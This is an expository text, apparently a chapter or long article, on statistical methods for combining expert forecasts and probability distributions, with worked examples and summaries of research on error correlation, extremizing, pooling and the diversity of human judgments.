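To find the best weight, we differentiate the expected squared error with respect to w and set the result to zero. This gives the weight that Bates and Granger derived in 1969:

w = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are always the same. The weaker expert should therefore get a positive weight if r < s/t.

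Suppose two experts' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 14 and correlation r. An equally weighted average beats the better expert only if r is below 104/280, or about 0.37. The best weights give the weaker expert positive weight if r is below 10/14, or about 0.71. The table shows the combined forecast's expected squared error, compared with 100 for the better expert alone.

| Error correlation | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, best weights | Best weight for the weaker expert |
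|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 66 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 84 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 94 | 0.19 |
| 10/14 | 124 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 85 | −0.59 |

When the correlation between the two experts' errors is between 0.37 and 0.71, including the weaker expert improves the forecast at a small weight but harms it at a weight of half. At 0.71, the weaker expert's error is the better expert's error plus unrelated noise, so the weaker forecast adds nothing useful.

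When r is above 0.71, the best weight for the weaker expert is negative, because that expert tends to make the same mistakes as the better one but on a larger scale. Suppose r is 0.9, the better expert says 105 and the weaker one says 112. Weights of 1.59 and −0.59 give a combined forecast of about 101, which corrects the better forecast by moving it away from the weaker one. This is risky if the correlation is only roughly known, since errors in the weights can add more error than the correction removes, so a cautious forecaster would use the better expert alone.

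If the weaker expert's t is more than about 1.73 times s, equal weights help only when the correlation is negative. If t is three times s, they don't help even when the correlation is −1, which is the same three-to-one limit that Herzog and Hertwig found for a single pair of forecasts. With optimal weights, the weaker expert deserves some weight whenever the correlation is below s/t. Since s/t is always positive, this includes any unbiased expert whose errors are uncorrelated with the better expert's, however inaccurate.

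These thresholds assume that we know which expert is better. When r is 0.5, the equal-weighted mean has an expected squared error of 109, against 100 for the better expert and 196 for the weaker one. Someone who relies on a single expert must choose the right one about 91% of the time to match the mean. For larger crowds, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that the simple mean can do worse than a selected individual if the selection favours skilled people. However, there is always some way of combining the judgments, fixed in advance, that does better than the individual.

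### A strong human estimate and three weak models

Low error correlation is little help if the other experts are much less accurate. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) show this with records of the work that software projects required. One of their four datasets, Kitchenham, covers 145 projects and includes a human estimate for each. They compared these estimates with three models: a regression on project size, an estimate from the three most similar projects, and a random forest. They split the projects at random 100 times, each time using 70% to fit the models and choose the weights and the other 30% to test the results.

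The three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with one another, which is unsurprising since all three used the same measure of project size. The human's errors correlated with the models' at only 0.31 to 0.34. Based on correlation alone, combining the human with the models should have worked well.

The equal-weighted mean was far less accurate than the human alone. Ihsine and Ihsine measured average absolute error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.239 means missing by a factor of about 1.27 and 0.455 by a factor of about 1.58.

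| How the weights were chosen | Average weight of the human estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Human estimate only | 1 | 0.239 |
| Lowest past squared error, no negative weights | 0.90 | 0.250 |
| Inversely proportional to past squared error | 0.61 | 0.318 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.455 |

Equal weighting did not beat the human estimate in any of the 100 splits. The three models were so similar that together they amounted to little more than one weak expert, but they received three quarters of the total weight.

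The thresholds for two experts explain the result fairly well. The human's weight of 0.61 under the inverse rule implies that the models' mean squared errors were between four and five times the human's, so their RMSE was a little over twice as large. At that ratio, equal weights would help only if the correlation was below about −0.4, and the best weights would include the weaker expert only if the correlation was below about 0.46. The actual correlation was about 0.33, so equal weights would not help, and even the best weights would lower the RMSE by only about 1%. The rule that gave the human a weight of 0.90 lowered it from 0.358 to 0.356, although it raised the average absolute error.

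The other three datasets contained between 63 and 499 projects and had no human estimates. In these, every way of combining the models did better on average than the model that had seemed best on the fitting data, by 1.3% to 8.6%. But the 100 splits reused the same projects, and after Ihsine and Ihsine allowed for this, none of these gains was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the loss from equal weighting in the Kitchenham data was.

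For one of these datasets, they could also fit the models to earlier projects and test them on 19 later ones. Equal weighting was then 1.6% worse than the selected model, whereas it had been 5.8% better with random splits. Nineteen projects are too few to be conclusive, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about gains measured with random splits, which mix past and future projects.

### Choosing the members of a group

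The right balance between accuracy and correlation depends on the size of the group. Ueda and Nakano's formula gives the average variance and the average covariance equal weight when there are two experts, but with 100 experts the covariance gets 99% of their combined weight.

Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, modeled how correlated errors affect the best choice of group members. They divided forecasters into types. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more with each other than with the errors of other types. In their model, the most accurate type should form the majority of a small group, while the type whose members' errors covary least with each other should dominate a large one.

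For example, suppose forecasters of type A have an error variance of 100 and an error covariance of 60 with one another. Those of type B are less accurate, with a variance of 180, but their covariance with one another is only 30. The covariance between an A and a B is 20. The table shows the best mix for groups of several sizes and compares its expected squared error with that of a group of only one type.

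| Group size | Best mix | Error of the best mix | Error of all A | Error of all B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 3 | 2 A, 1 B | 64.4 | 73.3 | 80 |
| 5 | 2 A, 3 B | 51.2 | 68 | 60 |
| 10 | 3 A, 7 B | 40.2 | 64 | 45 |
| 100 | 21 A, 79 B | 29.3 | 60.4 | 31.5 |

A single A is much more accurate than a single B, but the combined forecast of five Bs is more accurate than that of five As. Choosing forecasters by individual accuracy would select only As, and a group of 100 As would have twice the error of the best mixed group of that size. The mixed group is also more accurate than 100 Bs, because the As' errors are only weakly correlated with the Bs'.

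Hogarth reached a related conclusion in 1978. According to Broomell and Budescu, he found that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. Using either result requires knowing how the experts' errors are correlated, which takes a longer record than finding out who is accurate. A group of 100 forecasters has 4,950 pairs, so sorting forecasters into a few types is also a practical way to reduce the number of covariances to estimate.

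Lamberson and Page's rule applies to very small and very large groups. In *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied the rate at which large groups should trade accuracy for diversity. They allowed for bias and for errors that vary with the outcome, as when a forecaster underestimates high values and overestimates low ones. They found that the trade-off is linear, so a given loss of accuracy always requires the same increase in diversity to offset it.

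By the ambiguity decomposition, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, so a one-point rise in diversity offsets a one-point rise in average squared error. In a very large group, replacing 80% of the As with Bs raises the average squared error from 100 to 164 and diversity from 40 to 136, so the squared error of the mean falls from 60 to 28. Replacing the remaining As would add another 16 to the average squared error but only 14 to diversity, so the squared error of the mean would rise to 30.

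## What disagreement does to combined probabilities

If experts give distributions instead of single numbers, the combined forecast must also include an estimate of its uncertainty, and disagreement among the experts can make that estimate too high.

The usual way to combine distributions is the linear pool, which is their weighted mean. The pool's probability for any outcome is the weighted mean of the probabilities that the experts gave it. Suppose two experts forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 4. With equal weights, the pool has a mean of 2 and peaks near 0 and 4. It gives only about 16% probability to outcomes between 1 and 3. Its variance is

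average variance of the experts' distributions + variance of their means

which here is 1 + 4 = 5. The second term is the diversity of the experts' mean forecasts. The ambiguity decomposition subtracts this diversity from the experts' average squared error, while the linear pool adds it to their average variance.

### When the pool is too wide

The variance of a good forecast should match the average squared error of its mean. Suppose this is true of every expert. Their average squared error then equals their average variance, and by the ambiguity decomposition the pool's mean has an average squared error of

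average variance − average diversity

The pool's variance is the average variance plus the diversity, so on average it is too large by twice the diversity. Knüppel and Krüger (2019) derive this result in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* and illustrate it with a simulation in which the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One expert sees only the first quantity, the other sees only the second, and nobody sees the third. Each expert forecasts the quantity they see, with a variance of 2, which is correct given what they know.

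| Forecast | Stated variance, on average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Either expert | 2 | 2 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Someone who sees both quantities | 1 | 1 |

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove a similar result for whole distributions. Their test of calibration uses the probability a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. For a calibrated expert, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The pool's probability is the weighted mean of the experts' probabilities, so it varies less than theirs unless the experts always agree. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, so that distribution is too wide.

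The extra width can be useful if the experts are overconfident. The experts with means of 0 and 4 have an average squared error of at least 4, whatever the outcome, yet each states a variance of 1, so if they often disagree this much, they are badly overconfident. If their average squared error were 9, the squared error of the mean would be 9 − 4 = 5, and the pool's variance of 5 would be right. But if their average squared error were 5, the squared error of the mean would be only 1, and the pool would be far too wide even though both experts were overconfident. In general, the pool's variance is right when the experts' average squared error exceeds their average stated variance by twice the diversity.

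### Does disagreement predict error?

In the simulation, the combined forecast is no less accurate when the experts disagree more, which rules out one possible reason for wanting the extra width. The experts' disagreement depends on the difference between the two quantities they see, while the error of their mean depends on the sum of those quantities and on the third. For independent normal quantities with equal variances, the sum and the difference are independent, so strong disagreement doesn't make a large error more likely. Knüppel and Krüger prove that disagreement adds no information about the squared error under broader conditions, which include normal distributions and weights that minimise the error of the mean. With other weights, disagreement usually adds a little information.

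They therefore propose a centred linear pool, which shifts every expert's distribution to the combined mean before averaging. This removes the disagreement term from the variance. When the experts' stated variances are right, the centred pool is still too wide, but only by half as much as without the shift.

They tested it on two models of American inflation, with forecasts from 1964 to 2018, and on 15 models of monthly stock returns from 1990 to 2015. All models had equal weights.

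| Forecast | Average stated variance | Disagreement | Pool's variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 1.494 | 0.124 | 1.618 | 1.031 |
| Inflation, two quarters ahead | 2.210 | 0.275 | 2.485 | 1.502 |
| Stock returns | 23.192 | 0.063 | 23.255 | 18.101 |

Centring improved the inflation forecasts slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant only two quarters ahead. Knüppel and Krüger say that the centred pool did better in both applications, but for stock returns the two methods' scores were the same to three decimal places. The ambiguity decomposition gives average squared errors of 1.155 and 1.777 for the individual inflation models, so the models overstated their variances by about 29% and 24%. Almost any method that narrowed the forecast would therefore have helped. Removing disagreement eliminated only 21% and 28% of the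 pool's excess variance. More informatively, squared errors had a correlation of only about 0.11 with disagreement, compared with 0.37 to 0.39 with the average stated variance.

If the experts give only point forecasts, without variances, their disagreement can be a reasonable guide to uncertainty, provided there are many forecasters and uncertainty changes a lot over time.

### Yes/no events and extremizing

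For a yes/no event, the linear pool is the mean of the experts' probabilities. Suppose the probability was 0.5 before anyone saw any evidence. Two experts then see different evidence, and each says 0.7. Their mean is 0.7, but someone who had seen all the evidence would usually be more confident.

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the event is going to happen and when it isn't. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and each expert's odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, so each expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by 5.44, which gives a probability of about 0.84. If both experts had read the same opinion poll, there would be only one piece of evidence and the answer would be 0.7.

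Extremizing means moving an average probability towards the nearer of 0 and 1. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast needs little extremizing when the forecasters are close collaborators, and a lot when the forecasts come from widely different sources.

Strictly, the average should move away from the prior, which may not be 0.5. If the prior was 0.9 and two experts with independent evidence each say 0.7, both have found evidence against the event. The combined odds are the product of the experts' odds divided by the prior odds, or 5.44/9, so the probability is about 0.38. Moving the average away from 0.5 would wrongly raise it above 0.7.

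We also need to know how much evidence the experts share. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that when the prior is known, moving the average away from it by a suitable fixed factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than plain averaging, assuming each additional expert's evidence is worth less than the last. But no single factor is ideal both when the experts have identical evidence and when their evidence is independent.

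### Why means lose information

Satopää argues in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that nearly every kind of average has this problem. He calls a combined forecast efficient if it uses all the information in the experts' forecasts. He proves that when calibrated experts have finite information and sometimes disagree, a method cannot be efficient if its answer always falls strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts. This result covers weighted and geometric means, and in most realistic cases medians and trimmed means.

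Calibrated forecasts vary more when the expert knows more. Someone who knew nothing about the next day's weather would give the same chance of rain every day, and someone who knew everything would always say 0 or 1. A forecast that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as any single expert's, but averaging the experts' forecasts reduces variation.

Satopää traces the loss to private information. Suppose the outcome is a number whose prior mean is 0, and two experts each forecast the sum of a shared piece of information and a private one. The mean of their forecasts counts the shared piece fully but each private piece only by half. Adding the forecasts would count the private pieces fully but the shared piece twice. If the three pieces are independent and equally variable, the best compromise is two thirds of the sum of the forecasts, or 4/3 of their mean.

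The same calculation works for n calibrated experts whose forecasts are equally variable and have a correlation of r with one another. The best linear combination moves their mean away from the prior by a factor of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the formula for the effective number of experts, except that r is now the correlation between their forecasts instead of their errors. The factor is 2 for two experts with unrelated information and 1 for experts with identical information. The people who guessed the weight of Galton's ox had all looked at the same animal, which helps explain why their plain mean was so accurate.

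Satopää's theorem doesn't imply that extremizing always helps. In one of his examples, two people estimate the chance that a die has landed on an even number. One knows only whether it shows a 1, and the other knows only whether it shows a 6. On a roll of 2, 3, 4 or 5 they say 0.6 and 0.4, and their mean of 0.5 is the correct probability given what they know together. On a roll of 1 they say 0 and 0.4, and their mean is 0.2, but the correct probability is 0 because the first person knows the number is odd.

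The assumption that experts are calibrated is a more serious limitation. Real forecasters also disagree because they make mistakes, and a method that treats all disagreement as a sign of different information will amplify those mistakes. Satopää acknowledges this and suggests a compromise between averaging and extremizing that depends on how much of the disagreement is error.

### Averaging quantiles

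A quantile is the value that an outcome has a given chance of falling below, such as 90% for the 0.9 quantile. We can average the experts' quantiles at each probability instead of averaging their probabilities at each value. For the normal forecasts with means of 0 and 4, averaging quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Quantile averaging always gives the same mean as the linear pool and never a larger variance.

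Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between the two methods according to why the experts disagree. They recommend quantile averaging when the experts are all estimating the same distribution with some random error, and the linear pool when the experts describe different futures, any of which might occur.

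They compared the methods on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates. In one version, two of the models also assumed that immunity wears off. The total number of cases in that version tended to be either 500 to 1,000, if the disease died out after one wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if it persisted. Quantile averaging put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where the total did not usually fall. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

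Whether immunity wore off made little difference to the number of cases at the epidemic's peak, and quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes for this measure. This rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, so their disagreement resembled random error. The percentages depend on which futures Howerton and colleagues simulated, but they support the rule.

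Wang and colleagues cite work by Busetti in which quantile averaging also did better when the individual distributions had large biases. However, it does not correct overconfidence, so if the experts' distributions are too narrow, the average of their quantiles can be too narrow too. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore proposes a method between quantile averaging and probability averaging. Quantile averaging can also produce a distribution that is too wide when the experts are calibrated. In Knüppel and Krüger's simulation, it gives the same distribution as the centred pool, with a variance of 2 when the squared error is only 1.5.

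### Trimming and averaging log-odds

Trimming a linear pool means dropping the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. This narrows the combined distribution, so it suits experts whose central forecasts are widely spread. Dropping the middle probabilities widens the distribution, which suits overconfident experts who agree. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate, trimming the extremes improved the pool's forecast of peak cases on 69% of outcomes.

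For yes/no events, another option is to average the experts' log-odds, the logarithms of their odds. This gives the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, which suits log loss. Averaging log-odds helps when the experts' errors are symmetric on that scale. Suppose the right probability is 0.9, or odds of 9, and one expert's odds are four times too high while the other's are four times too low. Their probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.69, whose mean is 0.83, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.9. The ordinary mean is too low because probabilities can't exceed 1, which leaves less room for overestimates than for underestimates when the right probability is high.

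However, averaging log-odds doesn't account for experts having separate evidence, so two experts who both say 0.7 still get a combined forecast of 0.7. The method is also very sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. A single forecast of exactly 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless another forecast is exactly 1, which makes the result undefined.

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of geopolitical events from thousands of people in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used a statistical model to estimate how different methods improved on the average individual's Brier score. For untrained people working alone, averaging probabilities 30 days before the outcome reduced noise, which lowered the score by about 0.07. But it also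 pulled forecasts towards 0.5 and lost information, which raised the score by 0.02.

Enough trimming removed most of this extra bias, though there was no principled way to choose the amount in advance. Averaging probits, which are similar to log-odds but use the normal distribution, removed nearly all of it without requiring such a choice. A Bayesian method did better still. It estimated how much of the disagreement was noise and usually moved the probit average away from 0.5. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes, did best in the one year with suitable data.

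The ranking changed when forecasters shared information. For crowds drawn almost entirely from one team, the Bayesian method did worse than the probit average because it treated some of the remaining noise as separate information. The differences between these methods were small and not statistically significant among superforecasters, the top 2% of participants, who worked together. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) likewise reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing.

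### Recalibration

Researchers can estimate the correction from past outcomes instead of guessing it. Satopää and colleagues fitted a formula that shifts the average probit up or down and makes it more or less extreme. This mostly did about as well as more complicated versions that also gave more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. At long horizons it sometimes added noise, especially for untrained teams, which had the least data. The test may also have overstated the benefit of recalibration, because the formula for each question was fitted to the outcomes of all the other questions, including later ones.

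For whole distributions, Gneiting and Ranjan tried two corrections in a simulation with three calibrated experts who had some shared and some private information. One correction narrows each expert's distribution before pooling. The other applies a fitted curve, taken from the beta distribution, to the pool's cumulative probabilities. They fitted the methods on 500 cases and tested them on another 500. The best expert had a log loss of 1.992 and the linear pool had 1.922, so pooling helped even though the pool was too wide. The corrections lowered the loss further, to 1.892 and 1.886.

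A correction fitted once can become out of date as the experts or the weights change. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) update the correction after each outcome. They tested this on nine exchange rates and American inflation, and accuracy improved most clearly where the original combined forecast was poorly calibrated. They also prove that the expected improvement in log loss can't exceed a measure of the original forecast's miscalibration. Recalibrating a nearly calibrated forecast therefore has little benefit, and a badly estimated correction can make the forecast worse.

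## Getting diverse judgments from people

Combining forecasts cannot add information that every expert lacks or cancel an error that they all share. How much error human experts share depends on who is on the panel, how the organiser asks the question, and what the members have heard from each other before they answer.

### Economists with different theories

In *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts* (1995), Batchelor and Dua studied 22 economists who contributed to Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that publishes American economists' forecasts and their average, called the consensus. The forecasts covered real gross national product (GNP), inflation, corporate profits and unemployment, each 6, 12 and 18 months ahead.

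Averaging lowers the expected error variance, but an average can still do worse than a particular forecaster, so Batchelor and Dua measured the probability that combining reduces the error variance. This probability differs from the expected gain, as the two unbiased experts described earlier, with RMSEs of 10 and 14, show. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a lower expected squared error than one of them picked at random. But it beats only the weaker expert, so the probability of a reduction is one half.

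Armstrong (2001), a handbook chapter also called *Combining Forecasts*, reports that averaging two of the economists lowered the mean squared error by 9.2%, and averaging ten lowered it by 16.4%. The other twelve added little. For n equally accurate experts whose errors have correlation r, the reduction should be (1 − r)(1 − 1/n), and both figures imply an r of about 0.82. At that correlation, averaging more economists could never lower the squared error by more than about 18%.

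The economists had also reported their theories and techniques. Armstrong gives the theories as 43% Keynesian, 20% monetarist and 12% supply-side, and the techniques as 48% judgment, 28% econometric models and 24% time-series analysis. *Combining Forecasts: An Application to Elections* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) reports how much error fell when Batchelor and Dua averaged the GNP forecasts of the 5% of pairs who were most alike and the 5% who were most different. The last column shows the error correlation that each reduction implies, assuming the percentages refer to squared error.

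| Pairs of economists | Reduction in error | Implied error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar theories | 11% | 0.78 |
| Most different theories | 23% | 0.54 |
| Most similar techniques | 2% | 0.96 |
| Most different techniques | 21% | 0.58 |

The differences are large, and the probability of a reduction also rose with diversity. But 22 people make only 231 pairs, so each row is based on about a dozen pairs, and one unusual economist could appear in several of those. It is also unclear whether theory or technique matters more. Armstrong says that mixing techniques helped less than mixing theories, perhaps because many economists used more than one technique. Yet for GNP, the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs is larger for technique.

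Each percentage compares a pair only with its own members, so a pair with one sensible theory and one bad one could show a large reduction and still forecast poorly. In *Blue Chip Rationality Tests* (1991), Batchelor and Dua found that forecasts relying on a mainstream economic theory and substantial judgment were more likely to be rational, which roughly means free of errors that the forecaster could have foreseen. Recruiting people for their unorthodox theories may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat.

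Mixing methods also improved forecasts of company earnings. Armstrong describes a study by Lobo and Nair of quarterly forecasts for 96 firms. Averaging two sets of forecasts based on analysts' judgment lowered the mean absolute percentage error by 0.6% compared with the average error of the two sets used separately. Averaging two statistical extrapolations lowered it by 2.1%, and averaging a judgmental forecast with an extrapolation lowered it by 5.2%.

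### Intuition and analysis

An organiser who can't choose the people can still change how they approach the question. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, randomly divided 152 participants into three groups and asked them for the dates of 40 historical events. One group had seven seconds per question and instructions to rely on intuition. Another had unlimited time and instructions to reason carefully and ignore first impressions. The control group had unlimited time and no instructions.

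The errors of two analytical judges had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for two intuitive judges, 0.16 for two controls, and −0.03 for one intuitive and one analytical judge. Individuals in all three groups were similarly inaccurate, missing by 186 to 203 years on average. Averaging the estimates of 48 judges from the same group reduced the error to 88 years for analytical judges, 82 for intuitive judges, and 79 for controls. Averaging the estimates of 24 intuitive and 24 analytical judges reduced it to 52 years.

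The size of this advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the mixed crowd's lead over the analytical one ran from 15 to 56 years, and with crowds of two it included zero. But Keck and Tang found the same pattern when 98 people forecast matches at the 2018 football World Cup and when 3,695 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Because they assigned people to groups at random, their results are better evidence of cause and effect than the economists' descriptions of their own methods. However, participants had no special expertise in most of the tasks, and specialists with settled habits might not change their approach so easily.

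### Picking a few proven forecasters

Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* for the second half of 2005. His growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick use his case to argue for a compromise between following the best forecaster and averaging everyone. They rank forecasters by past accuracy and average the forecasts of the top few, typically three to six.

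They tested this on 40 laboratory datasets, in which nearly 1,400 participants estimated things like temperatures and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six economic indicators from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1969 and 2009. The table shows absolute errors as a percentage of the average individual's error. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

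| Forecast used | Laboratory | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's mean | 63% | 79% |
| Best person in the last round | 88% | 85% |
| Best person over all past rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 66% | 74% |
| Small crowd, chosen on all past rounds | 58% | 76% |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best person. Their advantage over averaging everyone was much smaller, and in the laboratory data it was not statistically distinguishable from zero on average, although crowds of seven chosen on their whole record did better. Among the economists, the top three from the previous survey were enough to beat the full panel. For the economists, "all past rounds" gave recent surveys more weight. The published version of the study (2014) covered 90 datasets and recommended crowds of five.

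The formula for correlated errors shows when a small selected group should beat the full panel. Suppose 50 forecasters have an average error variance of 100 and an error correlation of 0.5. The squared error of their mean is 51. Five selected forecasters with the same correlation will do better if their average variance is below 85, while a single forecaster would need a variance below 51. With a correlation of 0.8, the full panel's squared error is about 80, and the five need an average variance only slightly below 96. When errors are highly correlated, the people left out add little, so even a slight edge in skill justifies dropping them. This may explain why so few economists were enough.

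Ranking people by accuracy can select people who think alike. Forecasters who did best in the same year may all have used the same model or made the same lucky bet. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, if the five chosen forecasters have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, their variances must average below 75, instead of 85, for the five to beat the whole group. Lamberson and Page showed that in a large group it can even be right to favour a less accurate type of forecaster. Mannes and colleagues measured the errors of the actual averages, so their results already include any extra correlation that selection caused, and small crowds still performed well. They could do worse when chosen from a panel dominated by one school of thought.

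On a small panel, selecting the best forecasters makes little difference. In another of their experiments, students used 11 economists' forecasts of the interest rate on Treasury bills over 24 periods. Averaging all 11 would have given an average error of 0.48 percentage points. Averaging only the top two from the previous period would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47, and the top six 0.46. Only 16 of the 80 students beat the policy of always averaging all 11. Soll, quoted in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, says the method is really meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to choose from.

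Very large crowds offer more scope for selecting skilled forecasters. In fantasy football, people act as managers who pick real players and score points for how those players perform. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), collected the records of about 2.5 million managers. The number of seasons managers had played and their past rankings explained 23% of the variation in their 2012–13 scores. Crowds of managers selected for their skill in earlier seasons beat the crowd as a whole. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* reports that these selected crowds performed worse as they grew, but that it was still worth using more than one manager. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also recommends small, select crowds for both polls and prediction markets.

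### Hearing other people's forecasts

Forecasters recruited for their differences may not stay different. *Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Kay, 1995) reported that the predictions of 34 British forecasting groups since 1987 had differed far less from one another than from the outcomes.

Ferderer and Freedman (2016) argue in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* that the Blue Chip economists became more alike over time. Between 1977 and 2011, the variance of their forecasts of economic growth fell by more than 70%, while the consensus became less accurate 18 to 24 months ahead. Computer models had become easy to share. By the early 1990s, one forecasting firm was giving others a version of its model and encouraging them to start from the consensus. A few years later, the firm twice won an annual award for the most accurate Blue Chip forecaster. The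 award had once given forecasters a reason to differ from the consensus, since only one of them could win. That incentive weakened because the $5,000 prize never rose with inflation and the press lost interest.

Ferderer and Freedman admit that much of this evidence on causes is anecdotal. The statistical evidence is also inconclusive, because disagreement trended down and long-range errors trended up over the same 35 years. Anything else that changed over that period, including the severity of the last recession, could produce the same association.

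In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), students in Zurich answered the same factual questions several times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average or everyone's individual answers, while others received no information about the group's answers. The students who saw other people's answers gave much less diverse answers and, according to Ferderer and Freedman's summary of the results, made larger collective errors.

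Convergence doesn't raise the error of the mean if the mean stays the same. The mean gets worse only if people move by different amounts and the ones who keep their estimates are the ones who are wrong. Suppose three people say 90, 110 and 130 when the outcome is 100. If the person who said 130 doesn't move while the other two move halfway towards the mean, the mean rises from 110 to 113.3. Convergence also does harm when an organiser mistakes it for independent confirmation.

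Discussion often gives some people's judgments more weight than others'. Armstrong describes an experiment by Rowse, Gustafson and Ludke in which 96 experienced firemen, in groups of four, judged how likely various situations were, such as a fire being in a private dwelling rather than a public building. Five formulas for combining their separate judgments, including one that weighted them equally, were all more accurate than the consensus the groups reached by talking.

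Yet discussion can help. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of more than 5,000 in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole audience's initial answers. The groups could pool reasons as well as numbers, and because they talked separately, a mistake in one didn't spread to the rest. The firemen's results concern a single group's consensus rather than an average of several, so the two experiments don't really conflict. General-knowledge questions may also suit discussion unusually well, since someone in the group may know a relevant fact.

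### Who talks to whom

In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2026) works out how the pattern of communication among experts affects the average of their forecasts. In his model, the errors of n unbiased experts all have variance v and pairwise correlation r. Each expert hears the forecasts of some of the others, averages them with their own, and reports the result. A decision-maker who doesn't know who talked to whom then averages the reports.

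Suppose three experts sit in a row and initially forecast 1, 5 and 3. The two at the ends hear only the middle expert's forecast, while the middle expert hears both of theirs. Each then reports the average of their own forecast and those they heard, which gives 3, 3 and 4. The combined forecast is therefore 3.33, although the mean of the original forecasts was 3. The middle expert's forecast entered all three reports, so its weight was 4/9 instead of 1/3.

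With communication, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is

v(r + (1 − r)Q)

where Q is the sum of the squares of the original forecasts' final weights. Without communication every weight is 1/n, so Q is also 1/n, which gives the earlier formula for correlated experts. Q can't be lower than this, and it rises as the weights become more unequal.

If everyone hears the same number of people, whether that is two neighbours or the entire panel, all the weights stay at 1/n. The reports are much more alike than the original forecasts were, but their mean is exactly the same.

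A large star, where everyone talks only to one central expert, is the worst of the sparse networks, those in which removing any link would cut someone off. With ten experts, the central one gets a weight of 0.46 and the others 0.06 each, so Q is 0.244 instead of 0.1 with equal weights. As the star grows, the central expert's weight approaches one half and Q approaches a quarter. The table shows how much this raises the expected squared error compared with averaging the original forecasts.

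| Number of experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.1% | 13.1% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 22.1% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 23.5% | 5.9% |

A dominant central figure therefore does the most damage when the experts' errors would otherwise be fairly independent, which is when consulting many experts helps most. The loss is small for economists, whose errors already have a correlation of around 0.8.

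Fernandes finds that the error in a star is lowest with 15 experts and rises if more join. The differences are small, though. The error, Q, is 0.244 with ten experts, 0.242 with 15 and never more than 0.25 after that, so adding experts beyond about ten brings almost no benefit. The model assumes that everyone is equally accurate and averages what they hear without favouring anyone. If the central expert is much better than the rest, their extra weight could be an advantage, but in a real meeting people may give that weight to whoever sounds most confident.

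### Asking one person twice

If only one person is available, a second estimate from the same person can help a little. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. Compared with averaging in another person's answer, averaging the same person's two answers improved accuracy about a tenth as much with no delay and about a third as much after three weeks. After three weeks people have probably forgotten much of what led them to their first answer, so their second answer depends less on it.

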